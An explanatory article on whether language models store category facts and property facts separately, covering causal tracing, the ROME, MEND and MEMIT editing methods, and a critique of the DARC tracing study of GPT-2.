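# How language models store and edit facts about categories and properties

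## Category facts, property facts and what storing them separately would mean

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. It learns many facts from training on large amounts of text. Given "A labrador is a type of", a competent model puts most of its probability on "dog", and its most likely answer to a question about the sound a labrador makes is "bark". Both facts are stored somewhere in the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Since the early 2020s, researchers have tried to find where such facts are stored and how to change a chosen fact without retraining the whole model. Making such a change is called knowledge editing.

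"A labrador is a dog" is a category fact, which places a thing within a kind. "A dog barks" and "a dog has four legs" are property facts, which give a behaviour, a part or some other feature. The thing a fact is about is its subject. A labrador barks and has four legs largely because it is a dog, and inferring a thing's properties from its category in this way is called property inheritance. Does a model store the two kinds of fact in separable ways, and does changing one change the other? Most of the relevant editing experiments use GPT-2 (2019), GPT-J (2021) and Llama-2 (2023). These models are weak by the standards of 2026, but their weights are public, so researchers can inspect and alter them.

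Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (labrador, is a, dog) or (dog, has, four legs). To test the fact, they turn the subject and relation into a prompt and have the model supply the object. To edit it, they swap the object, so that (labrador, is a, dog) becomes (labrador, is a, cat). In *TAXI*, a set of test questions for edited models, Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen (2024) also give each category, such as dogs, a set of properties (wags tail, barks) that subjects in the category, such as the pitbull, inherit. Their edit specifies only a subject and its new category, and they use the properties afterwards to test the edited model.

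### Where the border blurs

"A labrador is a mammal" is grammatically a category fact, but Powell and colleagues list "is a mammal" as a property, in the same column as "barks". *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2024) treats mammal as a category, and its data include the cat once as an animal and again as a mammal. Both choices are defensible, because "mammal" names a kind and is also shorthand for hair, warm blood and milk. But the choice affects what a study can find. A study that classifies "is a mammal" as a property may find that some properties behave just like categories because of that classification.

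Hampton (1982), in *A demonstration of intransitivity in natural categories*, pointed out that no explicit criterion easily separates "Birds have wings" from "Birds belong to the class of winged things". He then tested whether people treat category statements as strict inclusion, with every member of the smaller class inside the larger one. Twenty students judged whether various objects were chairs, beds, lamps and so on, and whether the same objects were furniture. In 22% of the relevant cases, a student accepted that the object was, say, a chair and that a chair is furniture, but denied that the object was furniture. A second experiment, with 22 students and eight general categories, gave 21%. Hampton had picked objects he hoped would produce this result, so the percentages show that people make such judgments, but not how often they do so in ordinary life. He concluded that "a chair is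 furniture" means that chairs typically are, which gives it the same logical status as "fruit grows on trees", a statement people accept even though they know that strawberries don't.

If he is right, property inheritance is unreliable even in people's reasoning. A property of animals passes reliably to mammals, then dogs, then labradors only if each link holds without exception.

### What psychologists thought the mind stores

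The question of whether category facts and property facts are stored separately long predates language models. In 1969, Collins and Quillian proposed that human memory is a network of concepts with labelled links. Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic describe the proposal in *Semantic Memory Redux*. "IS-A" links join terrier to dog and dog to mammal, while "HAS" and "CAN" links attach properties. Each property is stored once, at the highest category it fits, so "breathes" is stored with animal and not repeated for dogs, terriers and fish. An exception, such as the penguin's inability to fly, has its own entry at a lower level. Storing properties this way saves memory, but questions that span more links should take longer to answer. To confirm that an Airedale breathes, for example, a person has to follow the links from Airedale to dog to mammal to animal.

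In the rival account, each concept has a list of features instead of a place in a hierarchy. A person judges that an Airedale is an animal by checking whether the features of animals are among the features of Airedales. The more features two concepts share, the easier the judgment, which explains why people are quicker to agree that an apple is a fruit than that a strawberry is.

Shoben, Rips and Smith (1978), who had proposed a feature model themselves, explained the difference in *Issues in Semantic Memory*. In a network, "a robin is a bird" is already stored and a person retrieves it, whereas in a feature model the person infers it when needed. They noted that every account requires some inference, since nobody has memorised that Julius Caesar was a living thing, but the accounts differ in which facts are stored. Collins and Quillian's network stores category links and derives most properties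 from them, while a feature model stores properties and derives the category. This distinction carries over well to language models, where it affects how one would edit a fact. If a model stores category links, one could redirect the link from labrador to dog, and whether labradors bark should change accordingly. If it stores only properties, there is no such link to redirect, and one would have to change the labrador's features to change its category.

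The human evidence favours features, though not consistently. Murphy and colleagues taught people invented hierarchies, so that nobody could rely on familiar facts, and timed their answers. Only one of four experiments produced the slowing that Collins and Quillian predicted. In that experiment, 22 undergraduates memorised bare sentences of the form "All PIMs are BOTs", and their times for true statements rose from 3.3 seconds for one link to 5.3 for two and 6.9 for three. When people instead learned what the creatures looked like, or saw the whole tree drawn out, the longest chains were among the fastest to confirm. Murphy and colleagues think climbing a hierarchy is a slow fallback, useful when someone has just heard of a new breed of dog. They also suggest that storing the same fact in many places is the better design if memory is plentiful and time is short. A network with billions of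 weights may not need to save space by storing each fact once either.

Rodriguez and colleagues raise the same dispute about language models. They start from Sloman's 1998 finding that people extend a new property from birds to robins more readily than from birds to penguins, even though they agree that both are birds. How far models do the same is an empirical question.

### The parts of a transformer

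GPT-2, Llama-2 and nearly every prominent language model since are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words; an uncommon name such as "Pekingese" may take several. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. Llama-2 7B, the version that Powell and colleagues edited, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. The vector at a given layer and token is called an activation.

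Each layer has two steps. First, attention moves information between tokens, only from earlier ones to later ones. In "A labrador is a type of", it can carry what the network has computed at "labrador" to the final "of". The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer then processes each token position separately and adds its output to the vector there. Researchers often describe MLP layers as a store of facts because they can act like a lookup table. When the incoming vector contains a pattern that stands for "labrador", the MLP layer adds something that makes the vector more dog-like. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final token into probabilities for the next token.

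A model's weights stay fixed after training, but the model computes new activations for each prompt. Strictly speaking, the model stores facts in its weights, and an activation shows what it has retrieved or computed by a given point in its computation. A researcher can find "dog" in the activation at "labrador" without knowing which weights produced it.

### Three senses of "separable"

In the plainest sense, storing category facts and property facts separately means that they depend on different layers, or on different components within layers. The usual test is causal tracing, which corrupts the subject in a prompt and then restores one activation at a time to see which ones bring back the right answer. If restoring an early layer brought back "dog" but only restoring a later layer brought back "four legs", that would be evidence of different locations. However, "dog" is a common word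 and an easy guess after "a labrador is a type of", so a gap between the layers might reflect how easy the answers are rather than a difference between categories and properties.

Two facts can also share a layer, a token and all 4,096 numbers and still lie in different directions. Think of the activation as a point *h* in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A linear probe, the simplest tool for reading an activation, computes a weighted sum: *w*<sub>cat</sub> · *h* scores how dog-like the point is, and *w*<sub>prop</sub> · *h* scores whether the thing barks. Now push the activation a distance α along some direction *v* that changes the category. The property score becomes

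*w*<sub>prop</sub> · (*h* + α*v*) = *w*<sub>prop</sub> · *h* + α(*w*<sub>prop</sub> · *v*)

and stays where it was only if *w*<sub>prop</sub> and *v* are perpendicular. Evidence for separable directions would therefore be a pair of probes that both work, together with a push along the category direction that leaves the property reading alone. There is a trap here. Nearly all dogs bark, so a probe for barking can score well by detecting dogs. Cases that break the correlation, such as birds that do not fly, are the ones that can tell a property direction from a category direction under another name. And perpendicular directions at one layer do not stop a later layer from combining the two.

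In the last sense, storing the facts separately means that one can change a labrador's category without changing its properties, and change a property without changing the category. Both tests are needed, because a model that derived a labrador's sound from its category would pass the property test but fail the category test. One could make labradors meow while leaving them dogs, but changing their category would also change their sound. The results also depend on the editing method. An overly broad edit can disturb facts that the model stores separately, and a very narrow one may affect only one phrasing of a single fact.

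A model can satisfy one of these conditions without the others. For example, facts stored in different layers may still change together if one layer feeds into the other.

### When a labrador becomes a cat

Suppose a researcher edits a model so that it completes "A labrador is a type of" with "cat". Any resulting change to facts the researcher did not specify is spillover. Spillover that should happen is called entailed change, and any other spillover is a side effect.

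| Fact before the edit | What should happen to it | If it changes |
|---|---|---|
| A labrador barks | Gives way to "meows" | Entailed change |
| A labrador has four legs | Stays, since cats have four legs | Side effect |
| A labrador is a mammal | Stays, since cats are mammals | Side effect |
| A poodle barks | Stays, since the edit does not concern poodles | Side effect |
| A labrador likes water | Unclear | Depends on how one reads the edit |

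Powell and colleagues use sets to define the rule precisely for the subject's own properties. The subject should gain the properties that the new category has and the old one lacked, and keep those that the two share.

Even the first row is less certain than it looks. Whales kept swimming after zoologists stopped classifying them as fish, and labradors reclassified as cats in the same way would still bark. When Powell and colleagues asked people to imagine such edits, the participants mostly gave the new category's properties. The rule therefore fits how people interpret the instruction, but it is a convention about the edit, not a law of logic. Rodriguez and colleagues raise the related objection that editing studies assume a change of category must show up directly in a model's behaviour, and leave out similarity. If a model infers properties from similarity, a labrador relabelled as a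 cat may still resemble dogs in every other respect, so the model's output could still include "barks" even if the edit changed the category as intended.

Even if, despite those doubts, the model's answer does change from "barks" to "meows", this would not show that the model stores the labrador's category and its sound together. A model on Collins and Quillian's plan would give the same result while storing "a labrador is a dog" in some weights and "dogs bark" and "cats meow" in others. The edit would change only the labrador's category. When asked what sound a labrador makes, the model would retrieve the new category, "cat", and infer "meows" from it.

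If the model still answers "barks" after an edit that makes the labrador a type of cat, that doesn't settle the question either. The model may store "labradors bark" as a separate fact, learned from the many texts in which labradors bark. Or it may store category and sound together under "labrador", and the edit may have only made it say "cat" after "is a type of", without changing what is stored. An editing method that targets one prompt can succeed without doing more than that. Whether the sound changes after the edit therefore doesn't show whether the model stores the two facts together or separately.

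In-context editing is the clearest example of spillover that doesn't show where facts are stored. This method states the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. Powell and colleagues opened the prompt with a sentence telling the model to imagine that the subject belonged to a different category, and many of its answers about properties changed. The stored facts were the same, so the new answers came entirely from how the model processed the prompt.

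Psychologists met the same obstacle in the 1970s, when they argued over whether people store mental images as pictures or as abstract statements. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, held that nobody can evaluate a claim about a representation without specifying the process that works on it, and that very different representations predict identical behaviour when paired with suitable processes. He thought only physiological data might decide the matter. Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that Anderson's theorem did not support his conclusions, and listed among Anderson's fallacies the claim that behaviour cannot tell rival models apart. This section needs only the weaker claim that one behavioural result, such as a property that changes after an edit, fits several combinations of storage and process.

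Language models offer something like the physiological data that Anderson wanted, because a researcher can measure and change every activation. Suppose probes find the labrador's category at layer 10 but its sound only at layer 20. The researcher changes the category component at layer 10 from dog to cat, leaves everything else alone, and lets the model finish. If the model outputs "meows", it was probably computing the sound from the category. If it still outputs "barks", the sound probably reached the answer by a separate route. Neither result is conclusive, because sound information may have been present at layer 10 in a form the probe could not detect.

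## How an editor locates and overwrites one fact: ROME

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes a fact in a language model by altering one matrix in one layer. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to test an idea about where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers, stores facts. They traced which activations a correct answer depends on, then rewrote weights that help produce those activations. If the tracing had found the right place, the rewrite should change the fact. Their examples are mostly about particular people, places and products, but later researchers applied the same procedure to kinds of animal.

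### Tracing a fact through the layers

Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", GPT-2 XL answers "Seattle". Causal tracing runs the model on this prompt three times.

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save the activation at every layer and token.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model loses much of the information about what the prompt concerns, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
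3. In the restored run, they corrupt the subject again but overwrite the activation at one layer and one token with the saved clean one. The model then finishes its computation without further interference.

The probability that the third run wins back is the indirect effect of the restored activation:

indirect effect = *P*<sub>restored</sub>(Seattle) − *P*<sub>corrupted</sub>(Seattle)

Repeating this for every layer and token and averaging over many facts gives the average indirect effect (AIE) of each position. Meng and colleagues used 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly and drew the noise ten times for each. The correct answer's average probability was 27% in the clean run and about 8.5% in the corrupted run, so the noise lowered it by roughly 18.6 percentage points.

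Restoring activations in two places recovered much of that loss. One was the final token of the prompt in the last layers, which is expected because the model's answer is computed from that position. The other was the last token of the subject in the middle layers. Restoring the single activation there at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the loss caused by the noise.

To find out what produces that activation, the researchers restored the outputs of MLP layers and of attention separately, ten neighbouring layers at a time because restoring a single layer made almost no difference. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. They then restored the clean activation but kept the MLP outputs at the same token at their corrupted values. This removed the benefit of restoring the activation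 low in the network but mattered little higher up. Keeping attention outputs corrupted produced no such pattern. The activation in the low layers therefore seems to help because the middle MLP layers then process it.

Meng and colleagues proposed that each middle MLP layer receives a vector identifying the subject and adds information about the subject's properties. In their account, attention in higher layers then copies the accumulated information to the final token. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well. If so, we have no particular reason to expect category facts and property facts to be stored in different layers.

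Some subjects don't fit the average pattern. For "Mitsubishi Electric", the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", not the last one, and a name like "labrador retriever" could behave the same way. The pattern also varies between models. Traces of GPT-J resembled those of GPT-2 XL, but early attention played a larger role. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more than MLP layers at the subject's last token. Tracing also doesn't show which weights supplied the information in a restored activation.

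### Rewriting one entry in a matrix

An MLP layer contains two matrices. The first, followed by a simple non-linear function, turns the incoming vector into a longer vector *k*. The second, *W*, turns *k* into an output *v* = *Wk*, which the layer adds to the token's activation. Meng and colleagues treat *W* as a key–value store: *k* is a key that identifies the subject, and *v* is a value that holds information about it. (These are unrelated to the "keys" and "values" in descriptions of attention.)

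Unlike a filing cabinet, the matrix has no separate slot for each fact. All the pairs share the same numbers. Put the existing keys side by side as the columns of a matrix *K*, and the corresponding values as the columns of *V*. The method assumes that training has chosen *W* to bring *WK* as close as possible to *V*. The edit should make a chosen key *k*<sup>∗</sup> return a new value *v*<sup>∗</sup> exactly, while disturbing the other pairs as little as possible. In symbols, it minimises the squared error ‖*ŴK* − *V*‖² subject to *Ŵk*<sup>∗</sup> = *v*<sup>∗</sup>. The solution is

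*Ŵ* = *W* + Λ(*C*<sup>−1</sup>*k*<sup>∗</sup>)<sup>T</sup>, with Λ = (*v*<sup>∗</sup> − *Wk*<sup>∗</sup>) / ((*C*<sup>−1</sup>*k*<sup>∗</sup>)<sup>T</sup>*k*<sup>∗</sup>)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *W*, *Ŵ* | The layer's second matrix before and after the edit |
| *k*<sup>∗</sup> | The key for the subject, such as "labrador" |
| *v*<sup>∗</sup> | The new value that this key should return |
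| *Wk*<sup>∗</sup> | The value that the key returned before the edit |
| *C* | *KK*<sup>T</sup>, a matrix recording which components of keys tend to be large, and which tend to be large together (their uncentred covariance) |
| Λ | The change in value that the edit requires, divided by a number that makes the result exact |
| <sup>T</sup>, <sup>−1</sup> | Transpose (here, turning a column of numbers into a row) and matrix inverse |

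Nobody can recover the keys from training, so the researchers estimate *C* from 100,000 keys that the model computes on Wikipedia text. The added term is a column of numbers multiplied by a row, which is what "rank-one" means. As a result, whatever key arrives, the output can only move along one line, in the direction of *v*<sup>∗</sup> − *Wk*<sup>∗</sup>. Keys differ only in how far their output moves. For any key *k*,

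*Ŵk* − *Wk* = (*v*<sup>∗</sup> − *Wk*<sup>∗</sup>) × ((*C*<sup>−1</sup>*k*<sup>∗</sup>)<sup>T</sup>*k*) / ((*C*<sup>−1</sup>*k*<sup>∗</sup>)<sup>T</sup>*k*<sup>∗</sup>)

Setting *k* = *k*<sup>∗</sup> makes the fraction 1, so the labrador's own output changes by the full amount.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose each key and each value has two numbers. In a value, the first number stands for "dog" and the second for "cat". Let the rows of *W* be (1, 0.5) and (0, 0), and let *C* be the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The fraction above then simplifies to (*k*<sup>∗</sup>·*k*)/(*k*<sup>∗</sup>·*k*<sup>∗</sup>).

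The labrador's key is *k*<sup>∗</sup> = (1, 0), which returns (1, 0), a dog. The edit should make it return *v*<sup>∗</sup> = (0, 1), a cat, so the output must change by (−1, 1). The rows of the edited matrix are (0, 0.5) and (1, 0).

| Animal | Key | Value before | Value after | Share of the full change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labrador | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 100% |
| Poodle | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) | (0.4, 0.6) | 60% |
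| Coyote | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 0% |

As a side effect, the edit makes the poodle's value more cat than dog. The poodle's key overlaps with the labrador's, so its value shifts by 60% as much. The coyote's value stays the same because its key is perpendicular to the labrador's.

The matrix *C* is there to limit this kind of damage. Suppose the two numbers in a key tend to be large together, so that the off-diagonal entries of *C* are 0.5. The poodle's share then falls from 60% to 20%, and its value after the edit is (0.8, 0.2), which still mainly represents a dog. In effect, the formula gives less weight to what the labrador's key has in common with ordinary keys and more to what distinguishes it.

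### Choosing the key and the value

To obtain *k*<sup>∗</sup>, the researchers feed the model short texts that end in the subject, each with a different random opening, and average the keys at the subject's last token. Averaging makes the edit depend less on the words before the subject.

ROME finds *v*<sup>∗</sup> by gradient descent. With the weights fixed, it adjusts the layer's output at the subject's last token, in at most 20 small steps, until the model completes the prompt with the new object. A second term in the objective penalises any change in the model's predictions after "{subject} is a". Meng and colleagues added it to prevent what they call "essence drift", in which an edit to one fact changes how the model categorises the subject.

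This penalty matters a lot here because "{subject} is a" is a category prompt. When a researcher uses ROME to change a labrador's sound, the penalty pushes the model to keep treating the labrador as a dog. If the labrador stays a dog, the penalty may be the reason, so the result is only weak evidence that the model stores sound and category separately. When the edit changes the category, the penalty conflicts with the term that rewards "cat" after "a labrador is a type of", because the penalty rewards whatever the unedited model would predict after "labrador is a".

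The penalty doesn't always work, either. After an edit naming Microsoft as the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, GPT-2 XL described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. The larger GPT-J, given the same edit, still treated it as a game. Another sample shows desirable spillover. After an edit that moved Liberty Island to Scotland, GPT-2 XL placed it near Loch Lomond. The researchers selected these samples, so we can't tell from them how often such results occur.

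### How well the edit works

To test editing systematically, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts to insert. They made 7,500 of these edits in GPT-2 XL, testing each one separately. The first two columns of results show how often the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one. The last column shows how often it still gives the correct object the higher probability for similar subjects that the edit should not affect.

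| Editor | Edited prompt | Rephrased prompt | Similar subjects unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a cap on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| MEND | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME was the only one of these editors to do well on all three measures. But the rephrased prompts test the same edited fact in other words, and none of the scores measures whether facts that should follow from the edit also change. ROME does much worse on that when the edit changes a category.

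The researchers also tried ROME at other tokens and layers. Edits generalised best at the subject's last token and around layer 18, close to where tracing had found the largest MLP effects. The researchers took this as confirmation that those layers store facts. However, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) notes earlier evidence that the places tracing identifies are not necessarily the best places to edit.

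### One activation serves both questions

In the prompts "A labrador is a type of" and "A labrador has", the activation at "labrador" is exactly the same at every layer, because attention carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones.

The edited matrix also receives the same key and outputs the same altered value in both queries. ROME cannot confine its change to the category question, because the model has not yet processed the question at this token. Any difference between the two answers must arise later, when attention at the following tokens draws information from the "labrador" position and the remaining layers process it.

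The argument is exact only when the opening words match. In "What sound does a labrador make?", different words come before the subject, so the subject's activation will differ somewhat. "Labradors" has different tokens, so its key may only partly overlap with the key for "labrador", as the poodle's did in the example.

The same reasoning applies to causal tracing. If two prompts have the same opening and the same noise, restoring the activation at "labrador" puts the same vector into both. If this brings back "dog" more strongly than "four legs", the immediate cause is that the model processes the vector differently at later tokens. This difference does not by itself show that the model stores the two facts in different layers.

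### Why the new properties may still be wrong

Changing a labrador into a cat at this token may not make the model more likely to predict that it meows. Gradient descent chose *v*<sup>∗</sup> to make "cat" likely after one category prompt, and the objective doesn't reward predicting "meows". Whether "meows" becomes likelier depends on the direction of the change to the activation. Many different vectors would produce the answer "cat". Some may resemble what the model computes for a real cat, while others may do little more than raise the probability of the word.

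ROME also doesn't erase what the rest of the network contributes. By layer 18, earlier layers have added information about labradors to the activation, and later layers may add more. If several layers contribute to "barks", as the tracing results suggest, changing one of them may not be enough. The model could then answer "cat" to one question and "barks" to the other.

If the model infers sounds from categories, the edit may also take effect too late to change the sound. For an ordinary mention of a cat, the middle MLP layers may take in "cat" and supply "meows". In the edited model, however, the labrador becomes a cat only at layer 18, after its activation has passed through many of those layers. The sound would change only if a later layer can make the same inference.

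The shared activation can also cause the opposite failure, in which an edit changes a fact that should stay the same. Cats and dogs both have four legs, but a vector that gradient descent tuned for one category prompt may still change the model's answer about how many legs a labrador has. Two edits to the labrador would also use nearly the same key, so they could interfere with each other.

### Other ways to edit a fact

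Fine-tuning continues training on the new statement, using gradient descent to adjust the weights until the model produces the desired answer. With a single example, it tends to overfit. In the results above, it made the new answer likely but also changed the answers for many similar subjects. Capping the size of the weight changes protected those subjects, but the edit then often failed when the researchers rephrased the prompt.

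*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced MEND, which trains small auxiliary networks to turn a fine-tuning gradient into a better-targeted change. For one example at one token, the gradient of a weight matrix is a column multiplied by a row, so these networks can work with two vectors instead of every entry in the matrix. Training rewards correct answers to rephrased versions of an edit and penalises changes to unrelated answers. MEND thus learns from its training examples how far an edit should spread, and standard training doesn't specifically teach it that changing something's category should also change its properties. *PropMEND* (2025) modifies MEND's training so that an edit also carries over to related knowledge.

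*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extends ROME to thousands of facts at once with a method called MEMIT. MEMIT spreads each change over several MLP layers, layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It first finds the layer 8 activation that would produce the new answer. Then, from layer 3 upwards, it updates each layer to supply a roughly equal part of the difference between the current activation and that target. MEMIT balances new facts against old ones and does not force any new fact to hold exactly. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J gave the new object a higher probability than the old one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 50.2% after 10,000 successive ROME edits.

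In-context editing puts the new fact in the prompt, and the edit lasts only while the fact is there. *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as an alternative to fine-tuning that needs less computation. It changes the timing problem because, in "Imagine that a labrador is a cat. A labrador has", attention can bring information about cats to the second "labrador" from the first layer onwards, and every later layer can process it. The activation there is still the same for a category question and a property question, but the model has computed it with the new category already available.

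### Editors since ROME

Researchers were still developing all of these approaches in 2026. *Fine-tuning done right in model editing* (2026) returned to fine-tuning, the simplest of them. For in-context editing, *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) replaced the long editing prompt with a much shorter one, and *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used reinforcement learning to improve the prompts.

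The largest family descends from ROME, and researchers call its approach locate-then-edit. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, express much of it as a single trade-off between two errors:

λ<sub>1</sub> × (error on the new facts) + λ<sub>2</sub> × (error on the old facts)

MEMIT minimises this sum. Letting λ<sub>1</sub> grow without limit forces the new facts to hold exactly, which gives ROME and its batch version, EMMET. Letting λ<sub>2</sub> grow instead gives *AlphaEdit* (2024), which permits only changes that preserve the outputs for a sample of existing keys. A newer variant, *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026), makes the change to each target activation sparse, so different edits overlap less.

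Much of this work aims at making many edits in succession without ruining the model. On Llama-3 8B, Liu and colleagues found that MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after 2,000 successive edits, whereas making 10,000 edits in one batch still worked. That problem matters less for someone who edits one fact about a labrador and then tests the result. The parts of the standard recipe that matter here have barely changed since 2022. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the key is still the activation at the subject's last token, and gradient descent still chooses the new value to produce one object after one prompt. Newer editors that follow this recipe also use a single altered activation for both the category question and the property question, and nothing guarantees that the properties will match the new category.

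## Tracing facts about kinds and parts through GPT-2: DARC

If a model kept facts about birds in some layers and facts about cars in others, causal tracing should produce a different profile for each topic. The facts that Meng and colleagues traced were too mixed to show this. In *Beyond Individual Facts*, Burger, Hu and Le (2024) therefore assembled about 122,000 facts sorted by topic, called DARC, and traced them through three sizes of GPT-2. Some topics follow a taxonomy (a hierarchy of kinds) and others follow a meronomy (a hierarchy of parts and wholes). DARC mostly compares subject matter, though this division makes it look like a direct comparison of category facts with facts about parts.

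### How the researchers built and traced DARC

DARC covers 34 concepts in four groups. One group runs from the American crow through its genus, family and order to birds in general, then to vertebrates and their close relatives, animals and eukaryotes. Another runs from the domestic dog to the same top levels. The other two groups are eleven human organ systems and nine car systems, such as brakes, ignition and exhaust. The facts for each taxonomic level exclude the level below, so the vertebrate facts in the bird group never concern birds. This rule keeps neighbouring levels from looking alike simply because they share facts.

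GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote most of the facts, in sentences of up to about 15 words. A second pass marked the subject and the answer in each. The researchers checked 25 facts per concept, 850 in all, and corrected three.

The researchers then traced each fact that a model completed correctly. GPT-2 XL correctly completed only 20% to 23% of the facts in each group, which left between 362 and 1,099 per concept. The researchers measured the average indirect effect for MLP layers at the subject's last token and for attention at the prompt's last token. As a baseline, they traced the mixed facts of Meng and colleagues in the same way.

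### Comparing two rankings of layers

Tracing gives each concept one number per layer. To compare two concepts, Burger and colleagues ranked the layers by their effect and computed the Spearman correlation between the rankings. With *n* layers and no ties, and with *d* as the difference between a layer's two ranks, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

It is 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. Here is an invented example with five layers, giving each effect in percentage points and its rank in brackets.

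| Layer | Crows | Brakes | Hearts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 (4th) | 1 (4th) | 5 (2nd) |
| 2 | 5 (3rd) | 4 (1st) | 3 (4th) |
| 3 | 8 (1st) | 3 (2nd) | 8 (1st) |
| 4 | 6 (2nd) | 2 (3rd) | 1 (5th) |
| 5 | 1 (5th) | 0.5 (5th) | 4 (3rd) |

For crows and brakes, the squared differences add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. For crows and hearts, they add up to 18, so ρ is 0.1, even though both concepts peak at layer 3. Two concepts can therefore have a high correlation without sharing a peak, or share a peak and have a low correlation. The measure also ignores the size of the effects, so a difference of a hundredth of a point between two layers counts as much as a difference of five points if both put the layers in the same order.

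### The result in GPT-2 XL, and in the smaller models

The table gives the average correlations for MLP layers.

| Comparison | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within birds | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Within dogs | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| Within car systems | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Within organ systems | 0.91 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| Birds with dogs | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Birds or dogs with cars or organs | 0.88–0.91 | 0.66–0.74 | 0.55–0.62 |
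| Cars with organs | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Baseline with any of the four groups | 0.39–0.46 | 0.34–0.60 | 0.11–0.36 |

Burger and colleagues focus on GPT-2 XL. Layer rankings are similar among concepts in the bird lineage and among concepts in the dog lineage. They are also similar between the two lineages, excluding the two top levels they share. Correlations between the lineages and the organ or car systems are lower. The researchers conclude that related facts, especially taxonomic ones, depend on similar layers. They found no such pattern for attention.

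The researchers did not find a distinct layer for any concept. From the American crow up to birds in general, the MLP effect peaks at layers 5, 4, 16, 5 and 15, in no clear order. Eight of the nine car systems peak at layer 4 or 5, yet their rankings correlate less well than those of the bird concepts, whose peaks are scattered. The two measures of location therefore give different answers about which group is more localised. The peaks are also low, at 3 to 14 percentage points in GPT-2 XL, and the researchers doubt whether effects this small can support firm conclusions.

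The evidence for a taxonomic pattern is weaker in the smaller models. In GPT-2 Medium, nearly everything correlates with everything else at about 0.9. Dog concepts correlate as strongly with organ systems as with one another (both 0.88), so a high correlation in this model can hardly reflect shared subject matter.

If the published figures are right, the taxonomic advantage disappears in GPT-2 Large, where car systems have the highest within-group correlation and dogs have the lowest. But three of the four within-group correlations exactly match the same groups' correlations with the baseline, and the fourth is 0.35 where the baseline figure is 0.55, which suggests a copying error.

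They also don't fit the figures for pairs of groups. A Spearman correlation is a dot product of two standardised rankings, so averages within groups limit the average between them. For 11 organ systems that correlate at 0.35 and 9 car systems that correlate at 0.60, the average over all organ–car pairs can be at most

√[(1 + 10 × 0.35)/11 × (1 + 8 × 0.60)/9] ≈ 0.51

The published figure is 0.72. Perhaps the researchers computed the between-group figures from group averages, which are less noisy and would correlate more strongly. If so, the within-group and between-group rows are not comparable for any of the models.

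Comparing pairs of groups with other pairs is safer, and only GPT-2 XL shows a moderate difference. In that model, birds and dogs correlate at 0.79, while either lineage correlates with the organs or cars at 0.55 to 0.62. The gap shrinks in GPT-2 Large, to 0.76 against 0.66 to 0.74, and is practically zero in GPT-2 Medium.

### Taxonomy as a topic, not a relation

Even a reliable difference would not show that GPT-2 stores category facts and property facts in different places. A fact belongs to DARC's taxonomic half because it is about crows or mammals, whether it gives their category, diet or anatomy. For the other half, GPT was prompted simply for facts about the respiratory system. The results include "Pneumothorax is a condition where air collects in the pleural space", which is partly a category fact, and "Hypoxia results from insufficient oxygen", which describes a cause, though neither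 fact names a part of anything.

Birds and dogs may therefore have similar profiles because both are animals, or because GPT-3.5 writes about animals in similar sentences. Writing style could also explain why the baseline differs from all four groups, since it is the only set of facts that Burger and colleagues did not generate with GPT. A test of the relation itself would keep the subjects fixed and vary the question, tracing "A crow is a type of" alongside "A crow has", with answers that are equally easy to guess.

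Some of the traced facts may not involve much recall. To show GPT how to mark up a fact, the researchers gave it the example "The first bronchi to branch from the trachea are the right and left main", with "bronchi" as both the subject and the answer. A model can complete that sentence by repeating a word from the prompt.

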